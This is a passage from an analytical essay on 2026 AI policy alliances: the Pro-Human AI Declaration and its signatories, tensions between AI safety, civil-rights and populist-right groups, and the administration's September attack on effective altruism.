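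In June 2026 the White House tried to use this division. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration was negotiating to displace some state AI laws in exchange for supporting the Kids Online Safety Act and rules on deepfakes, with Blackburn leading the talks for Congress. The deal tempted child-safety groups, as Leicht had tempted AI safety groups, to accept the loss of other groups' laws in order to win their own. The package would have combined a law EFF considered dangerous with the loss of state laws it wanted to keep.

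### Whether the differences can wait

Some organisers think safety advocates should put off arguments about principle because they urgently need a broader base. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with groups that have power of their own. He argues that people will protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and that the unaccountable companies safety advocates fear are behind all of these concerns.

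John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to "take side roads to get to the destination". He would start with parents' worries about chatbots and neighbours' worries about data centres, then ask them to think about superintelligence. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gives similar advice in *Where is the AI safety movement?* in Waging Nonviolence. It wants campaigners to connect arrests caused by faulty face recognition with insiders' warnings about human survival. Its examples include Robert Williams, a black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after software misidentified him.

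A civil-rights lawyer would worry about Sherman's image of side roads, because to the lawyer Williams's arrest is a wrong to be put right, not a way to interest people in something else. Akshyae Singh, who trains video-makers to explain AI risks, comes closer to the lawyer's view. He grew up in India and doubts that any solution will benefit him if "brown people don't have a voice" in designing it. A movement that took Singh's concern seriously would have to let its new members change its demands.

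Leicht, writing from the safety side, objects that a movement that includes a demand for every group will lose sight of the risk of extinction. He also fears that unions and child-safety groups will stop inviting safety organisations to their meetings because safety organisations attract hostile super PACs. A new ally can be a liability in other ways. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its work with the public and parted with him about two weeks later, after recordings emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

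Public-interest groups mainly fear that their partners will trade rights away. A former Biden administration official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Some Packard interviewees also had doubts about bringing the communities together. A group that lends its name to a safety coalition can help the coalition look representative, then lose its influence once negotiations begin.

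Montoya-Boyer's appearance at ARI's press conference suggests a third approach. She took part and used the event to state what the Leadership Conference would not give up. This deals with the brittleness that Stix and Maas warned about, because a partner who knows the limit in advance can't claim to have crossed it by accident. Safety groups could respond by publicly promising to oppose any federal safety law that displaced state civil-rights laws, however good its provisions on catastrophe. In their September letter, they and their allies told Congress not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". That wording still allows Congress to trade a state's discrimination law for a strong federal law on catastrophe, although the demand for a minimum that states could exceed comes close to ruling this out.

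## Alliances across left and right, and the 2026 attack on effective altruism

Safety groups have also looked for partners among people who oppose much of what the Leadership Conference works for. In early 2026, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen signed a statement about AI alongside unions, evangelical leaders and former aides to Donald Trump. Six months later, the Trump administration was denouncing effective altruism as un-American.

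### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 33 principles under five headings, which range from human control of AI to the liability of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute convened the drafters, who worked on the declaration in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in late January. At least 94% of those present approved each principle. Hardin (2026) announced the result on 4 March in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Dawn reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, presented the declaration as hopeful about AI's "incredible opportunities" and opposed only to a race to replace people.

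| Kind of organisation | Some of those that signed |
|---|---|
| Unions and labour bodies | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
| Faith groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
| Conservative groups | Institute for Family Studies |
| Progressive and pro-democracy groups | Public Citizen, Common Cause, Protect Democracy, Progressive Democrats of America, TechEquity |
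| AI safety groups | Future of Life Institute, Encode, ControlAI, PauseAI, Alliance for Secure AI |

The individual signatories include Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; the broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; and Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network. Signing was easy, since signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and the list also includes a travel agent and a 12-year-old boy.

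Two of the declaration's principles bear directly on democracy. One says that decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life require "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". A company that destroyed its rivals' chips in a pivotal act would break this rule, and so would a president who tried to cancel state AI laws by executive order. The other opposes development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which would rule out any irreversible handover to AI. The declaration also repeats the institute's 2025 demand for scientific consensus and public buy-in before anyone builds superintelligence. Other principles oppose AI monopolies and bailouts, and protect speech, religious practice, association and personal data.

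The drafters called human control "non-negotiable", so they treated it as a limit on what anyone may do with AI, however good the results. They also refused legal personhood to AI systems and opposed designing systems that would deserve it. Effective altruists who worry about the welfare of AI systems may find that hard to accept, though Effective Altruism Estonia signed. Most signatories gave up little by stating these commitments, but critics say the safety community never makes statements of this kind.

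The declaration never mentions discrimination, elections or courts. Its principles on liability and on explaining failures might help someone whom a biased program refused a flat, but none treats discrimination as a wrong in itself. The drafters may have found it hard to agree on a clause about discrimination. One signatory, Ryan T. Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, has written books against same-sex marriage and against the medical treatment of transgender children. Many progressive signatories regard both as matters of civil rights.

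In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and 9% disagreed. By eight to one, respondents preferred human control with accountability over speed with minimal regulation. A choice between human control and a cancer cure five years sooner would have been a harder test of that preference.

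### Who did not sign

Many of the best-known rights organisations were missing from the list as of May 2026, including the ACLU, the NAACP, the Leadership Conference, EFF, EPIC, CDT, Access Now and the AI Now Institute. None of them appears to have explained why, and some may never have received an invitation. But Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, signed as president of the Signal Foundation, and Marc Rotenberg, who co-founded EPIC, signed as founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

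Some of these groups do sign broad statements about AI. The AI Now Institute lists EPIC, Data & Society, Fight for the Future and Gebru's research institute among the signatories of the People's AI Action Plan, which progressive groups issued in 2025 in response to the White House's plan. None of those four signed the declaration. The Economic Security Project and Demand Progress's education fund signed both.

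The absent groups could have had different reasons. EFF and CDT might have worried that the principles on protecting children would lead to age checks. A civil-rights group might have wanted a clause on discrimination, or might have refused to appear beside Bannon. Only the last reason would be a judgment about the safety movement's allies, and nobody has publicly given it.

### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

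The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a more permanent body with a similar name. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". It aims to coordinate work on state, federal and international policy, to design safe and open AI systems, and to help countries other than the United States and China act together. It also wants to create demand for better AI products and develop messages that move people "from concern to action".

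Its members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI Safety Asia, Aspen Digital and the Atlantic Council. Its steering committee includes the Omidyar Network, a major public-interest donor, and the Future of Life Institute, a major safety donor, along with Project Liberty, which the billionaire Frank McCourt founded to give people control of their own data. The two donors therefore share responsibility for its direction. This is a closer relationship than signing the same letter, because they have to agree repeatedly on what to do next.

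"Democratized" is ambiguous here, as it is elsewhere. The coalition complains that a handful of corporations decide how AI works and who owns people's data. It mainly proposes open technology, better incentives and coordinated policy, all of which could weaken the corporations without giving citizens a vote.

### The case for working with the populist right

A law that one party passes alone may not survive the next election, so AI companies may be able to wait out rules that only Democrats support. People who fear a catastrophe within years have a particular reason to want lasting rules. Most bills also need 60 votes in the US Senate, which neither party usually has, and the 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium would have been impossible without Republicans.

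Safety groups also need allies because their main worry is not the public's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that people ranked extinction lowest among their concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships, in research by the Seismic Foundation, which applies marketing to AI safety. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the paper that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

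Joe Allen of Humans First, a former correspondent on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, makes a more principled case. Attack of the Fanboy quotes him describing the declaration as "the product of painstaking consensus" between people ranging from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "quasi-Luddites". He argued that every human being deserves a say, including ideological opponents, which is close to Christiano's reason for democracy. If AI will change everyone's life, a campaign that admits only progressives excludes nearly half the voters from a decision that belongs to them.

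The alliance has also led some conservatives to criticise a Republican administration. In Hardin's announcement, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families. The Future of Life Institute ran its own campaign in Republican states, with up to $8 million for advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky and three other states. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

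### The case against it

Kat Tenbarge, reporting for Spitfire News, attended a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety incubated the group, which is now independent. The audience seemed mostly liberal, and all three organisers who spoke came from the left. Allen sat at the back. The group's director of conservative coalitions, Amy Kremer, co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she did not enter the building.

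Tenbarge mainly objects to who would enforce the laws that the alliance wants. Republicans need Democratic votes to pass these laws, but once they pass, Trump's administration would enforce the federal ones and governors such as DeSantis the state ones. The left would have little say in how the powers it helped create were used. She gives the example of the Kids Online Safety Act, whose Republican co-sponsor, Senator Blackburn, had strongly implied that its purpose was to keep children from reading material online that might make them transgender.

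Tenbarge also noticed a contradiction. Nearly everyone in the room raised a hand when an organiser asked who was worried about mass surveillance, yet Humans First was then campaigning for a Florida bill that she expected to require age checks. The bill would stop children from using companion chatbots without a parent's permission. She warned that hackers had already stolen identity documents collected for such checks. Allen dismissed the backlash against age verification when she raised it with him.

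Alexander McCoy, who directs the group's work with the left, defended the alliance at the meeting by saying that he had made "weird bedfellows", including people he agreed with on almost nothing else. This addresses the complaint that he associates with the wrong people, but not Tenbarge's point about enforcement, because an ally who will decide whom to prosecute under a bill is different from one who only votes for it.

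How dangerous that is depends on how the bill distributes power. A law that lets an attorney general punish platforms for content "harmful to minors" is much easier for a hostile official to misuse than one that requires a company to publish its safety tests and lets anyone injured by its product sue. DeSantis has suspended two elected prosecutors, accusing them of neglecting their duties, so Floridians have reason to read the enforcement clauses of any AI bill closely. Coalition members who disagree about transgender rights can still agree to keep such discretion over enforcement out of their bills.

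Employing someone is also different from signing a list with them. The January rally supported an attempt to stop Congress from confirming the result of an election. By giving one of the rally's organisers a senior position, Humans First decided that her views on elections mattered less than her help with AI. That decision fits the weakest version of the claim about the safety community. The evidence would be stronger if Humans First had helped her to challenge an election.

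Signing the declaration beside Bannon is much weaker evidence. Bannon went to prison for defying a congressional subpoena about the effort to overturn the 2020 election. But the other signers include Common Cause, which has worked on voting and government ethics since 1970, and Protect Democracy, which former White House lawyers founded to resist authoritarian government in the United States. If Bannon's signature made the safety groups unreliable on democracy, it would make these two groups unreliable as well.

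### The attack of September 2026

The attack on effective altruism began when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September with a public note. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes the note as saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." More than a hundred million people reportedly read the note within a day. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei then issued their own warnings, and Amodei spoke of the need to "pace" AI development.

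Shares in chipmakers and other companies that depend on data centres fell sharply. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thinks this explains Trump's response, because Trump dislikes anything that upsets the stock market. On Monday 14 September, Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax when he spoke by telephone to a technology conference that day.

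Trump did not single out a philosophy in those remarks, but the Defense Department posted a picture of him with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to Scribner, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary responsible for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Hegseth had already mocked "defective altruism" in February, during the dispute with Anthropic. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

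Sankar's essay appeared in The Free Press on the same Monday as Trump's posts. He starts with effective altruism's impartial ethics and asks why effective altruists should put their own country, species or children first if every being's welfare counts equally. He then argues that their money runs through the institutions that build and govern AI, and that they want to restrict Americans' access to the most important technology of the century. He thinks effective altruists, like Lenin's vanguard, claim special insight into the future and a right to force others to comply.

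Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military and the immigration police, and he became an Army Reserve officer in 2025. Palantir could lose business if Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons became standard. Thiel, an early donor to MIRI, co-founded Palantir. None of this refutes the essay, but its warning about who controls AI comes from an executive whose company helps the government use AI.

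Part of the comparison with Lenin is fair. Yudkowsky's pivotal act would have let a few people with special insight coerce everyone else, and CA23 could cite the public's moral failings as a reason for a company to hold power. But the comparison fails on how each group responded to losing an election. When Lenin's party lost the election to Russia's Constituent Assembly, it dissolved the assembly by force after one day. Safety donors spent millions backing Bores, and when he lost, they went on to the next race. If the polls are right, most Americans also seem to agree more with the people Sankar calls a vanguard than with Sankar about the danger. He is right that regulation restricts access, but so do laws on prescription drugs, and voters can change either.

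### Two charges of elitism

The administration, much like the public-interest movement, objects that a small, rich and unelected group wants to decide the future of AI for everyone else. Both trace that group's grants from one organisation to another. They also share a suspicion about motives. David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, says companies like Anthropic talk about safety so that the resulting rules will handicap their competitors, and Raji had raised a similar worry about licensing.

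They want opposite policies, however.

| Question | Public-interest critics | The administration and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Who has too much power over AI? | AI companies, their investors and very rich donors | Donors and experts who want to slow AI down |
| Should AI companies face stronger rules? | Yes, including rules on discrimination and privacy | No, because China might overtake the United States |
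| Should states keep their AI laws? | Yes | Congress should displace most of them |
| What limits should there be on government surveillance with AI? | Congress should forbid some that is now legal | Existing law is enough |

Trump's remark about guardrails shows the disagreement most clearly. A president's intelligence protects no one if the president is the danger, and the rule of law exists so that citizens don't have to depend on how intelligent their president is. Sankar writes that effective altruists agree only that "you should not be in control". But under the policy he defends, ordinary people would control AI mainly as customers, and as voters once every four years.

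Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares the AI safety community to the researchers and officials who worked on online disinformation, whom it regards as a "censorship industry". It argues that in both cases, supposedly neutral experts used government ties and media pressure to install themselves as overseers. It particularly objects to proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. METR is an outside evaluator that tests Anthropic's models. Its chief executive has argued for open borders, and the organization works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

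Evaluators with legal powers would need rules about who appoints them, what they may see and how a company can appeal, and AI Now would probably agree. But opinions about immigration do not affect whether a model can write a computer virus, and federal funding is odd evidence of hostility to an administration that controls the federal budget. The comparison also applies to people on both sides of the divide, because much of the work on disinformation came from digital-rights and pro-democracy groups, so safety researchers and voting-rights researchers could both be treated as enemies.

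### Who amplified the attack

The debate soon focused more on who was manipulating whom than on AI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build AGI, investigated Coxon's past with his son's help. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) concluded that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry, and that a network of effective altruists had helped him choose when to act. In October, Wang (2026) published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford. The report alleged a premeditated effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown through political committees, charities and research groups.

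Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed sincere, and planning does not make a protest false. Rosa Parks was secretary of the NAACP's Montgomery branch, and local leaders had been looking for a suitable case against bus segregation before police arrested her in 1955, but the segregation was still real. Coordination would matter more if Coxon had hidden a payment or lied about what his colleagues believed. The coalition's plans show that the safety movement coordinates its messages, as serious campaigns do.

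In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the Midas Project's Model Republic, Johnston (2026) asked the same question about the attackers. He described many accounts on X suddenly attacking former employees and others who had warned about AI, some with long threads "exposing" them. He also described tabloid articles that looked planted. Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups had promoted much of this, and that their story of a paid "psyop" had reached the White House. He conceded that many well-funded groups also campaign about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

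A November follow-up, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns appeared to run through a marketing company called Urban Legend. Most posts disclosed no payment, but one was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI, the non-profit in Leading the Future's network. Others had connections to Innovation Council Action, a group with ties to one of Trump's AI advisers.

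Model Republic inferred most of the payments from patterns in the posts, so it described them as "likely". The Midas Project is a critic of AI companies and therefore a party to the dispute. The influencer campaigns began long before September, so they cannot by themselves explain an outburst that followed a resignation and a fall in share prices. The findings do not show that anyone paid Sankar or the officials who posted for the Defense Department. Sacks had attacked effective altruism for years, and a Breitbart columnist was already accusing it of a "globalist" plot in May.

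The industry seems to have paid to spread hostility towards AI safety, though some of the people who led the September attack had long held their views. Hiding the payments still wronged readers, who cannot properly judge an endorsement without knowing that somebody paid for it. Public First's anonymous donors raise a similar problem.

### What the attack did to alliances

No major civil-rights or digital-rights organisation appears to have publicly defended effective altruism in September. Several had supported Anthropic in court that spring, after the government punished the company in March for what it said. In September, however, the government was mostly insulting a philosophy, which officials are free to do. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that officials may criticise a group but may not coerce others into punishing it for its views. The ACLU represented the winning side,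 the National Rifle Association, despite disagreeing with it about guns. If the administration had penalised donors for being effective altruists, the ACLU would have had good reason to defend them too.

Left-wing writers mostly attacked both sides. Futrelle ridiculed the conspiracy theory and doubted that Breitbart's "far-left" billionaires existed, but he thought effective altruism had far worse excesses than gloom about AI. Gyauch-Lewis joked that the administration was hostile to both effectiveness and altruism, then argued against the movement too. Four days after Trump's posts, Torres warned in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that Anthropic's share sale would send billions of dollars to what Torres called a dangerous cult. Duncan, a software engineer, described what he saw as the rationalists' history of race science and "affection for autocracy",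 and asked who would check the people who want to check AI.

These writers had formed their views of effective altruism for their own reasons, and it would be unfair to treat them as the administration's helpers. But anyone following the news that month would have seen the movement condemned from both sides, and few people outside it explaining that most supporters of AI regulation have no connection to it.

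Public-interest organisations responded more quietly, by continuing to work on legislation. That same month, Public Citizen, Common Cause and Consumer Reports signed the joint letter to the Senate, which did not commit its signatories to any view of effective altruism. An incompletely theorized agreement helps here because partners who never endorsed a philosophy don't have to defend it when the government attacks it.

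Nolan and Forlini reported a fear that the attacks would undo the emerging agreement on AI rules. The attacks probably put more strain on the right. Public Citizen already opposed Trump's AI policy and lost nothing by continuing to do so, while a Republican who worked with safety groups now had to defy the president on an issue he had made personal. Bannon had signed the declaration in March, and two months later Breitbart, which he used to run, published its column about the globalist plot. Conservatives who distrust AI companies can accept both the declaration and the column, because the declaration condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and many of them would put effective altruists in that fringe.
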